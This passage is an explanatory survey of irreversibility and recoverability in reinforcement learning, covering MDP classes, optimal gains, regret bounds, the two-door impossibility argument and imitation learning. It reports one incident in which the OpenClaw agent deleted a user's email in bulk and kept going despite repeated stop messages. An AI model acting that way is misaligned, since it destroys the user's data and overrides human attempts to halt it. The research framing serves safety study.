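# Irreversibility and recoverability of objectives and outcomes in reinforcement learning

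## Environments, rewards and three kinds of loss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it to play games, control robots and train language models. This approach depends on the agent being able to try again after an error, which is often possible. But an agent can also cause damage that nobody can repair, miss reward that it can't make up later, or end up with an objective that its designers can no longer reconstruct. Research on irreversibility and recoverability examines when these losses occur, whether anyone can foresee them, and what designers can do about them.

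People who build or evaluate a reinforcement learning agent need to keep both its mistakes in the world and the objective it acts on correctable. Researchers use "recoverable" for both, and in more than one sense, so it helps to ask each time what is being recovered, who recovers it and with what help.

### The basic model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that learns when to heat a room. The state is the room's temperature. The agent can turn the heater on or off, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings. Over many rounds it settles on a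 sensible policy.

States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the room is at 65 degrees and the heater is on, it makes no difference how the room came to be at 65. (In a real house it might, because the walls hold heat. The designer would then have to add the temperature of the walls to the state.)

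Rewards arrive over time, and a designer has to decide how much the later ones count. One way is discounting: most people would rather have a hundred dollars today than a hundred dollars next year. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 R_3 + \cdots\right],$$

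where $R_k$ is the reward that the agent earns $k$ steps after leaving $s$ under the policy, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, ten steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred for $\gamma = 0.99$, and rewards far beyond it hardly matter. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, offers another way to read the formula: the agent adds up its rewards at face value, but at every step the whole process may stop for good with probability $1-\gamma$.

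The main alternative to discounting is the long-run average. The gain of a policy is the average reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity, and the optimal gain of a state, $g^*(s)$, is the highest gain that any policy can reach from that state. For example, if a shopkeeper judges the business by its average daily takings over many years, a bad opening week has a negligible effect, but losing the lease may lower the best average still within reach. The optimal gain can therefore differ from one state to another.

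Regret measures the reward lost while learning. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the usual definition, which compares the reward that a gain-optimal policy would collect with what the learner collects in the same time. An example is the gap between a new courier's earnings in the first month and those of an experienced colleague on the same route. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the learner's average reward approaches that of the optimal policy.

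Regret depends on the state from which the agent and the reference policy are compared. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts both from the same state and lets each face the consequences of its own actions. Suppose the new courier wrecks the only van on the first day and earns nothing afterwards, while the experienced courier goes on earning 1 a day. The regret then grows by 1 every day. Other work compares the two in the states that the learner actually reaches. The experienced courier would also earn nothing with a wrecked van, so the new one has no regret from the second day on. As Plaut and colleagues point out, this measure counts a ruined agent as a success, and it is close to useless for studying permanent mistakes.

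### State, reward and objective

Whether an action is reversible depends on what the agent can do. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) gives the example of a vase, which people handle with care because they know that breaking it is irreversible. Dai, however, imagines someone who has dropped a glass and has only some glue at hand, and remarks that classical physics is fundamentally reversible, although reversing an event can take a great deal of work. During a robot's development, human operators replace its worn parts and clear its workspace, which restores states that the robot could never have restored by itself.

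Reversibility is harder to define when actions have random outcomes. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes between strong and weak reversibility. A policy strongly reverts an action if, from every outcome, the agent can end up only in the earlier state, and only weakly reverts it if that state is one of several possible end states from every outcome. A claim that an action "can be undone" needs a probability, and usually a time limit as well.

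A late delivery is a different kind of loss. If a courier promises a parcel by noon and delivers it at three, the parcel and the van still end up where they would have been after an on-time delivery, but the courier has lost the punctuality bonus. How much this matters depends on the number of deliveries. Over a career of ten thousand deliveries, one lost bonus barely changes the average, but in a contract for five, it is a fifth of all the bonuses available.

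These two questions can have opposite answers. Stirring cream into coffee is irreversible, but it is what the drinker wanted. Dai uses this example to argue that safety depends on whether the agent can still earn as much reward as before, and so calls an MDP recoverable if every state has the same optimal gain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also defines recoverability in terms of value: an agent that switches to the optimal policy at any time regains most of the value, and the loss from earlier mistakes shrinks over time. Neither definition requires the agent to return to an earlier state.

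Conversely, an agent can permanently lose reward on a fully reversible detour. Suppose a courier who earns 1 per step takes a wrong turn and earns nothing during the five steps needed to return to the same corner. The size of the loss depends on the horizon, even though the map is the same. Under the long-run average, nothing is lost, because the optimal gain has not changed. With discounting, the detour destroys a fraction $1-\gamma^5$ of the value the courier had at the start of it, which is about 5% for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 41% for $\gamma = 0.9$. If the whole job lasts only ten steps, the detour loses half the total reward.

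The effect is not limited to small examples. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) considers finite environments in which the agent can travel between all states, except some that every policy eventually leaves. These environments are recoverable in the value sense if the effective horizon grows over time. With a fixed discount factor $\gamma$, the horizon stays the same length, so recovery would have to become faster and faster, and the same environments are not recoverable. Whether an environment is recoverable in this sense therefore depends on how the designer discounts future rewards.

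The same distinction between state and resources applies to software agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents built on large language models, divides an agent's state into its context (the text it currently works from) and the changes it has made to the outside world. An operator can always roll back the context by cutting text off the end, but can reverse changes to the outside world only in part, to an extent that depends on the action. The time and computation already used cannot be recovered, even if the rollback is complete.

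### When the objective itself goes missing

The third kind of loss is of the objective itself, as when someone deletes the only copy of an agent's instructions. This loss is recoverable if someone can still work out what the instructions were.

Any engineer can write the thermostat's reward down again in one line, but many agents have rewards that nobody can state exactly. Developers learn these rewards from people. They either infer the reward from how a person behaves, or ask people which of two results is better and train a reward model to predict the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this approach to language models. Developers take a model already trained on a large amount of text, fine-tune it (train it further) to follow instructions, and then use reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty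 for drifting too far from where it started. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers now also use rewards from a program that checks the answer.

Lambert notes that in standard RLHF, each prompt comes from a fixed collection and the model's answer does not affect the next prompt. A terrible answer in training therefore does no lasting damage to later prompts. When a model has access to someone's files and accounts, however, each of its actions changes what it finds at the next step.

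Fine-tuning can also make a model lose its earlier behaviour. Konduru (2026) argues in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* that once training has overwritten a model's parameters, no general procedure can restore that behaviour exactly without retraining or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the old parameters). The same parameters carry many behaviours, so developers can't simply subtract the last change. The claim covers only exact restoration and leaves open how close an approximate repair could come. Developers can reload a checkpoint if they have one; otherwise they have to infer what the old model did from whatever records they kept.

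An agent can also lose an objective while it is working. Willison (2026) published Summer Yue's account of using the AI agent OpenClaw to sort email. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the agent's context to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting mail in bulk and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

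In this case the objective was easier to recover than the mail. Yue remembered the instruction and could retype it in seconds, while recovering the mail depended on the mail service and its trash folder. If the instruction had existed only in the agent's context, every message might well have been restored without anyone being sure what the agent was supposed to do with them.

### Why learning by trial runs into permanence

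An agent that knew the transition probabilities and rewards in advance could plan around dangers. A reinforcement learning agent starts without them and has to estimate them from experience. Because outcomes are partly random, the agent learns little from trying an action once. Q-learning, a classic algorithm that estimates how much each action is worth in each state, is guaranteed to find the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. Methods that first build a model of the environment also need repetition, because they estimate each transition probability from how often the transition occurred.

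Many algorithms go further and steer the agent towards whatever it knows least about. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses the example of R-MAX, which gives any transition the agent does not yet know well a bonus equal to the largest reward in the environment. An untried step over a cliff edge then looks as attractive as that reward. This does no harm if the agent can always come back, and the guarantees for such algorithms assume that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that authors present this assumption as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems violate it. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to the launch pad, and a skier who drops into a valley without a lift cannot get back up.

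Learning a risk by trial and error conflicts with avoiding irreversible loss. If a manoeuvre wrecks a vehicle once in a hundred attempts on average, a learner that tries it a hundred times, barely enough to estimate a rate that low, has a 63% chance of wrecking the vehicle. It gets evidence of the danger only by wrecking the vehicle. Plaut and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards, yet they say nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can make up for any error later.

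One way to avoid real damage during learning is to train in a simulator, where the learner can try any action in any state any number of times and a crash wastes only a few seconds of computing. This may be enough for a narrow task with a faithful simulator. Plaut and colleagues doubt that it is enough for more general agents, which will eventually meet real-world situations that their training did not prepare them for, and in which models often behave unpredictably. The agent is then exploring again, whether or not its designers intended it to, and a crash would damage a real vehicle.

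## Testing whether a known environment allows recovery

Designers who know every transition in an environment can find out before training whether the agent could make a permanent mistake. This is possible for board games, many simulators and fully specified machines. The designers have to work out which states the agent can reach from each state, and how much reward it can get there in the long run.

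Suppose a warehouse robot has four possible locations, called Dock, Aisle, Annex and Pit. It can move both ways between Dock and Aisle. From Aisle it can also go through a one-way door into Annex or roll off a ledge into Pit, and it can't come back from either. At each step the robot stays where it is or moves. Moving gives no reward. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 in Dock or Annex and 0 in Aisle or Pit.

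### Which states can reach one another

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability. Dock and Aisle by themselves would form a communicating MDP. In a communicating MDP, the optimal gain is the same in every state, because the agent can always travel to the most rewarding region, and any reward lost on that one trip does not affect the long-run average.

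A weakly communicating MDP has one set of mutually reachable states that the agent can never leave, and possibly other states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. Suppose the robot arrives in a crate, and any first action puts it on the dock. It can never get back into the crate, but this does no harm because the optimal gain is again the same from every state.

Yu and Heidt (2026) explain in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that in a multichain MDP, the most general class, a single policy may settle into different regions of the state space, some better than others. Dock and Aisle by themselves form a multichain MDP, since the policy "always stay put" keeps the robot in whichever of the two it starts in, but a better policy could move it to the other. Mistakes can become permanent only if the MDP is also not weakly communicating. The full warehouse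 is not weakly communicating, because no action leaves Annex and no action leaves Pit.

A quick way to check whether an MDP is communicating is to have the agent choose actions at random, giving every action a nonzero probability. The MDP is communicating exactly when this random walk keeps returning to every state (Boone, 2025, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*).

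Authors define these terms differently. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses "weakly communicating" for what most authors call "communicating". The meaning of "ergodic" varies even more. Some authors use it to mean that every policy keeps visiting every state, and others to mean that at least one policy does.

The diameter $D$ of an MDP measures how long a return can take. Boone defines it as

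$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\left[\text{steps until the agent first reaches } s'\right],$$

which is the expected length of the fastest trip between the two states that are hardest to connect. For Dock and Aisle alone it is 1. If the ramp back to Dock is slippery and only one attempt in ten succeeds, it is 10. For the whole warehouse it is infinite, because no policy leads out of Annex. A finite diameter and a communicating MDP are the same thing.

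Dai proposes a related measure that counts the reward forgone on the way instead of the steps. If the highest reward per step is 0.5, the robot forgoes 5 over ten attempts at the ramp. If it could earn almost 0.5 per step while climbing, the trip would take just as long, but the robot would forgo very little reward.

### From the graph to a gain for every state

Yu and Heidt build their method on an older decomposition by Bather, which also serves as a test procedure:

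1. Draw an arrow from each state to every state that an action could lead to. Only possible moves matter here, not how likely they are.
2. Find the groups of mutually reachable states that no action leaves. In the warehouse these are Annex and Pit. Set them aside, together with any states from which every policy ends up in them. In what remains, delete every action that could lead into the part set aside, and search again. Without its exits, Aisle forms a group with Dock. Repeat until no states remain.
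3. For each group, compute the best average reward for an agent that stays inside it. This gives 0.5 for Dock and Aisle together, 0.5 for Annex and 0 for Pit.
4. Decide for each group whether to stay or leave. Yu and Heidt treat this as a stopping problem: the agent moves between groups without earning anything, and when it decides to stop, it receives the average reward of the group it is in. The best expected payoff from a state is that state's optimal gain.
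5. Compare the optimal gains.

In step 4, a robot in Dock or Aisle can get a gain of 0.5 by stopping or by leaving for Annex, or a gain of 0 by leaving for Pit. Its optimal gain is therefore 0.5, the same as in Annex. The optimal gain in Pit is 0.

The deletions in step 2 matter when outcomes are random. Suppose the door to Annex is locked, and each trip from Aisle back to Dock carries a 1% chance of slipping into Pit. Arrows still run both ways between Dock and Aisle, but a robot that made the round trip fifty times would have about a 40% chance of ending up in Pit. The procedure therefore deletes the risky return and puts Dock and Aisle in separate groups. Researchers in program verification call these groups maximal end components. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes an end component as a set of states where some strategy can stay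 forever, visiting each state infinitely often.

Once the optimal gains are known, a designer can also calculate the permanent cost of each single action:

$$\text{loss}(s,a) = g^*(s) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, g^*(s').$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The loss is never negative, because $g^*(s)$ already assumes the best choice. In the slippery warehouse, Dock has an optimal gain of 0.5 and Aisle has one of $0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.495$, so stepping from Dock into Aisle lowers the expected long-run average reward by 0.005 per step. The risky trip back adds no further loss, because a robot in Aisle has no better option. The whole loss therefore comes from entering the aisle, even though the accident happens on the way out.

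Finding the groups takes little computation if the graph fits in memory. For a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ arrows, *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) gives a bound of the order of $\min(n^2, m^{1.5})$ operations. The usual obstacle is the size of the graph, since even a machine with thirty on-off switches has more than a billion states. Researchers have therefore developed symbolic algorithms, such as *INTERLEAVE* (2025), which handle whole sets of states at a time.

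### Recoverable without a way back

Dai's definition of recoverability needs only the comparison in the last step:

$$\max_{s} g^*(s) - \min_{s'} g^*(s') = 0.$$

Reachability matters only through its effect on the optimal gains, as four versions of the warehouse show (with the ramp safe again):

| | Original | No Pit | No Pit, Dock pays 0.9 | No Pit, Annex pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal gain in Dock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
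| Optimal gain in Aisle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Optimal gain in Annex | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Optimal gain in Pit | 0 | – | – | – |
| Largest minus smallest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Pit makes the original warehouse unrecoverable. Going into Annex is as irreversible as falling into Pit, but it does not reduce the gain. If the designers fence off the ledge, the warehouse becomes recoverable, although it is neither communicating nor weakly communicating.

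If the reward in Dock is then 0.9 instead of 0.5, Annex becomes a trap, even though the walls and doors are unchanged. If Annex has the 0.9 reward instead, the best policy is to go through the one-way door as soon as possible, and a rule against irreversible actions would keep the robot out of the better room forever.

So a designer who changes the reward has to recompute the gains. Only a weakly communicating MDP is recoverable under every reward. Any other MDP has two separate regions where an agent could stay forever, and at least one of them has no exit. A reward of 1 in the other region and 0 everywhere else makes the region with no exit a trap. If the objective is likely to change after deployment, it is therefore safer to test whether the graph is weakly communicating.

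### What the long-run average hides

The result can depend on extremely small probabilities. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a state with reward 0 that leads, with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, to a state where the agent receives reward 1 forever. The gain of the first state is 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$ and 0 if $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. Leaving one very rare transition out of the model can therefore give the wrong answer. Even the correct answer may be of little use, because if $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and each step takes one second, the agent waits about 32 years on average to reach the second state.

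A small chance of unavoidable breakdown can make a dangerous environment count as recoverable. Suppose that at every step, in any state and whatever it does, the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing permanently and ending up in Pit. Every policy then eventually ends in Pit, so every state has an optimal gain of 0. By Dai's definition the warehouse is now recoverable, and driving off the ledge on the first day counts as no loss. Real machines wear out, so it makes sense to leave unavoidable failure out of the model or to measure value over a limited horizon.

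The average also leaves out the reward the agent loses on the way to a good region. Yu and Heidt construct an example in which two policies both reach a gain of 1, but one takes a shorter route that loses $K + 2$ more reward than the longer one, where $K$ can be arbitrarily large. In such cases, the diameter or Dai's cost measure usefully supplements the comparison of gains.

### Recovering fast enough

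Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, directly address the speed of recovery. They do not assume that the environment has observable states, so their definitions use the history of actions and rewards. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still attain the best long-run average reward. Here the long-run average is an upper limit, which the agent must approach repeatedly but need not sustain.

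Their stronger condition, value stability, also limits the loss from catching up. In a value-stable environment, an agent that makes $k$ poor choices and then learns how the environment works can keep pace from then on with one that has acted optimally from the start, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than $k$.

An environment can be recoverable without being value-stable. In a staircase environment, the ground floor gives a reward of 1 per step, all other floors give nothing, and each action moves the agent one floor up or down. After climbing $k$ floors, the agent needs $k$ steps to come down, so it can always recover, but its loss grows in proportion to $k$. A lift that returned the agent to the ground floor in one step from anywhere would make the environment value-stable too. In a communicating MDP with finitely many states, the expected time to return never exceeds the diameter,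 however long the agent has been making mistakes. Ryabko and Hutter prove that all such MDPs are value-stable.

For environments that contain traps, they define a worst-case optimal value, which is the average reward the agent can still be sure of attaining, whatever finite sequence of actions it has taken. This value is 0 in the original warehouse, and 0.5 if Pit is removed and Dock gives a reward of 0.9.

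*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* carries the idea over to discounted rewards. Its assumption that the loss from earlier mistakes shrinks over time reads, in full,

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\left[V^*(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[V^*(h_{<t})\right]\right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V^*$ is the best discounted value from step $t$ onwards, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. The first term is for an agent that follows the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from the beginning, and the second is for an agent that follows the worst possible policy until step $t$ and then switches to $\pi^*$.

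With a fixed discount factor, even Dock and Aisle on their own fail this test. The worst policy leaves the robot in Aisle at step $t$, one move away from Dock, and that move earns no reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next step carries 1% of the weight of the whole future, so the robot has lost 1% of its value. The loss stays at 1% however large $t$ is, because the robot always needs one step to return.

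Now suppose the reward at step $t$ is weighted by $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, one of the discount functions the paper suggests. The horizon then lengthens roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, and the next step carries about $1/(2\sqrt{t})$ of the remaining weight. The unrewarded move therefore loses 0.5% of the value at step 10,000 and 0.05% at step one million. Pit still fails the test, because a robot in Pit loses all of the value however long its horizon is.

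The horizon must not grow too fast either. If it is a fixed multiple of the time elapsed, an agent that explores for one whole horizon loses a constant fraction of the reward it could have earned so far. The guarantee in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that regret grows more slowly than time therefore requires the horizon to do the same.

Discounting can lead even a fully informed agent into a trap. The same paper points out that the optimal discounted policy may then have regret that grows in proportion to time. For example, suppose the robot earns a single bonus of 10 for driving into Pit, and its discount factor is 0.9. Staying in Dock for ever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$, while going to Aisle and then over the ledge is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the robot drives into Pit even though it knows the whole map. After about twenty steps it would have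 earned more by staying in Dock, and the gap grows by 0.5 with each further step.

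## What a learner cannot guarantee when mistakes are permanent

The tests in the previous section need a complete map of the environment, but a learner usually has to act before it has one. A short proof shows that if a learner without a complete map can make permanent mistakes, no algorithm can guarantee that regret will grow more slowly than time.

### Two doors

A robot must go through one of two doors at its first step, and the door locks behind it. In environment A, door 1 leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and door 2 to a room that gives 0 forever. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. The doors look the same from the outside.

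Let $p$ be the probability that the robot picks door 1. It has seen nothing that could tell A from B, so $p$ is the same in both. Over $T$ steps, the best policy earns $T$ in either environment. In A, the robot earns $T$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, so its expected regret is $(1-p)T$. In B, its expected regret is $pT$. The two add up to $T$ whatever $p$ is, and so

$$\max\{(1-p)T,\; pT\} \geq \frac{T}{2}.$$

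Flipping a coin gives an expected regret of exactly $T/2$ in both environments, and no strategy has a lower expected regret in whichever environment is worse for it. A better algorithm or a faster computer doesn't help, because the learner has no decisions left after the first step. With $k$ doors, of which only one is good, there is some door that the learner chooses with probability at most $1/k$. If that is the good door, the expected regret is at least $(1-1/k)T$.

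Waiting does not help either. Suppose the robot can stay outside for a reward of 0.5 per step or open a door that leads to a reward of 1 per step forever in A and 0 forever in B. The environments look the same until the robot opens the door, so it waits the same average number of steps, $w$, in both. Each step of waiting loses 0.5 in A, for an average total of $w/2$, and each step after opening the door loses 0.5 in B, for an average total of $(T-w)/2$. These add up to $T/2$, so the average regret is at least $T/4$ in one of the environments.

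Marcus Hutter published an example of this kind in 2005, and Plaut and colleagues call their version "Heaven or Hell". They write that an untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so an agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

### What a designer can assume instead

The proof works only if the designer can't exclude either environment, so every positive result has to add an assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three groups: that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it has outside help.

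The most common approach is to assume that the agent can recover from any error. One version resets the agent to the start at regular intervals. If someone carries the robot back to the two doors every 100 steps, it can try door 1 once and lose at most 100, however long it runs. Another version assumes a communicating MDP. Both assumptions are convenient, but they exclude the cases in which permanent mistakes matter.

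The agent may need very little prior knowledge. In the example, it only needs one bit, which door is bad. Most work that relies on prior knowledge uses constrained MDPs, in which the agent has to keep a separate cost below a limit. Some of this work assumes that the agent knows from the outset which actions cause a catastrophe. Other work gives the agent one completely safe policy, but still resets the agent periodically. The drawback is that somebody has to know the dangers beforehand, which is hardest in the unfamiliar situations where the agent most needs that knowledge.

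The robot can ask a mentor which door to take. This takes the mentor's time, and the advice is only as good as the mentor's knowledge of the doors. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking less and less often.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) presents TUCRL, an algorithm that needs no prior knowledge and whose regret grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Despite the paper's title, this doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the paper assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out reachable traps. The warehouse with the ledge violates this assumption, since a robot in Pit can't return to Dock.

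TUCRL does solve the problem that arises when designers list states that can never occur, as they often do. In a standard test problem about a taxi, the states are all combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations are unreachable. UCRL, an older algorithm, is as optimistic about the unknown as R-MAX, so it keeps trying to reach these states, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. TUCRL stops treating a transition to an unseen state as possible once it has tried the action enough times without success. The required number of tries grows with time, so TUCRL occasionally treats the transition as possible again.

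Fruit and colleagues also prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In their example, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step, or try an action that gives no reward but leads with probability $\varepsilon$ to a state that gives 1 per step. If $\varepsilon$ may be zero, the agent can't tell from a long run of failures whether the action rarely works or never works. An algorithm that finds the better state in a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is positive can't also keep its regret logarithmic in $T$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero. The example contains no trap, so the agent loses only time and can stop trying the action at any time.

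### Judging the agent from where it has ended up

There is another way to get a positive result, which Plaut and colleagues count as a less obvious form of assuming recoverability: the designer changes what counts as success. The designer then judges the agent only from its current position, as in the example of the courier with the wrecked van. An agent is asymptotically optimal if

$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

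in every environment of a given class. Here $V^*$ is again the best value still attainable, and $V^{\pi}$ is the value of what the agent actually does. In the strong version, the difference itself goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, only its average over time has to.

In the two-door example, every robot passes this test from the second step on. Even a robot in the bad room is behaving optimally, because every action there earns 0. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make the same point about the definition in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, writing that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally."

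This standard is attractive because agents can meet it in very large classes of environments. One such class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including those where the agent cannot see the full state or where states never repeat. In this class, Thompson sampling achieves a version of asymptotic optimality in which the expected difference goes to zero. The agent keeps a probability for each candidate environment, draws one at random, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, and draws again. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that an agent called Inq achieves the strong version if its horizon is bounded. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more from exploring.

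*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* needs its recoverability assumption to get from asymptotic optimality to regret that grows more slowly than time, and calls the assumption unavoidable. As the example of the two doors shows, without this assumption an agent can lose everything at the first step and still be asymptotically optimal.

### Agents that try everything

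One could hope that asymptotic optimality is merely a weak guarantee, and that agents which satisfy it will usually avoid traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove something much worse. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Take the event "the agent gets destroyed". The agent will then either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring its destruction about, which for an advanced agent in the real world would mean a great loss of capacity. (They point out that even a pen gives a person this ability, as psychiatric hospitals know.)

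An event is accessible as long as a recognisable situation keeps recurring from which some computable plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. The "No Heaven" assumption also requires that, in the true environment, the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum. For the known asymptotically optimal agents, the same result holds even without this assumption.

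The proof repeats the two-door argument indefinitely. Suppose the agent carries out some plan $n$ times from a recurring situation and then never does so again. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent completes the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable and equally consistent with everything the agent has seen. In it, the agent repeatedly passes up a value of 1 and gets less, so it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The agent must therefore try every computable plan from every recurring situation infinitely often. Each attempt at a destructive plan succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so the probability of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is below 1% after 5,000 attempts.

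Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It assumes that the dangerous situation recurs in a positive fraction of all steps.

The theorem does not establish when the accident will happen, and it concerns agents that must do well in *every* computable environment, including ones that reward the 5,001st jump off a cliff. It does not apply if the designer is willing to dismiss such environments.

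Cohen and colleagues also warn against the usual alternative of assuming a communicating environment. Algorithms that assume normally distributed noise often do only slightly worse on real noise, but algorithms that assume recoverability may fail catastrophically because they don't account for the possibility of catastrophic failure.

An agent can also give up the guarantee and stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent, which weighs the possible environments by their probability. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives nothing before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming, 1/4 to $i = 0$, and less and less to later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for never trying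 it. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent takes action 0 from then on. It may miss higher rewards as a result, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. They give the example of one of them wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, and never trying it.

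### Copying someone who knows the way

An imitation learner doesn't have to open the doors itself, because it learns from an expert's demonstrations. But it will still make mistakes, and their consequences depend on whether the expert's way of acting would repair them.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns from a human driver. The driver's previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly, so the car learns to brake if it has just braked. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking and ends up in situations the demonstrations never covered.

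In DAgger, an interactive method, the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in the states it reached, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far. A third method, FAIL, needs no further input from the expert. The learner tries actions in the environment or a simulator and chooses those that bring its next states close to the expert's.

Spencer and colleagues compare the three in small environments with one good state, which costs nothing, while every other state costs 1 per step. The expert stays in the good state and, if moved out of it, takes the action that leads back. The environments differ only in how long the way back is. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step over $T$ steps, its extra cost can grow as follows:

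| | Return takes one step | Return takes $k$ steps | No return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | $T^2\varepsilon$ | $T^2\varepsilon$ | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| FAIL | $T\varepsilon$ | $T^2\varepsilon$ | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| DAgger | $T\varepsilon$ | $kT\varepsilon$ | $T^2\varepsilon$ |

For $T = 1000$, $k = 10$ and one error in 10,000 steps, $T\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $kT\varepsilon$ is 1 and $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100. Cloning can do badly even when a single step would repair the mistake, because the expert never left the good state and so never demonstrated that step. DAgger learns the step by querying the expert in the states the learner reaches. Where no action leads back, the expert's advice after a mistake cannot help, and all three methods are equally vulnerable to mistakes.

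These rates assume that the learner can't reproduce the expert's policy perfectly, so some error remains however much data it has. They are also worst-case rates. On seven standard control tasks, Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning nearly always matched the expert's performance to within the expert's own variation, and concluded that the tasks were too easy to show how errors compound.

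### The price of one wrong action

Later work replaces the number of steps with a loss of reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the recoverability parameter as

$$\mu = \max_{s,a,t}\left\{Q^{E}_t(s, \pi^{E}(s)) - Q^{E}_t(s,a)\right\},$$

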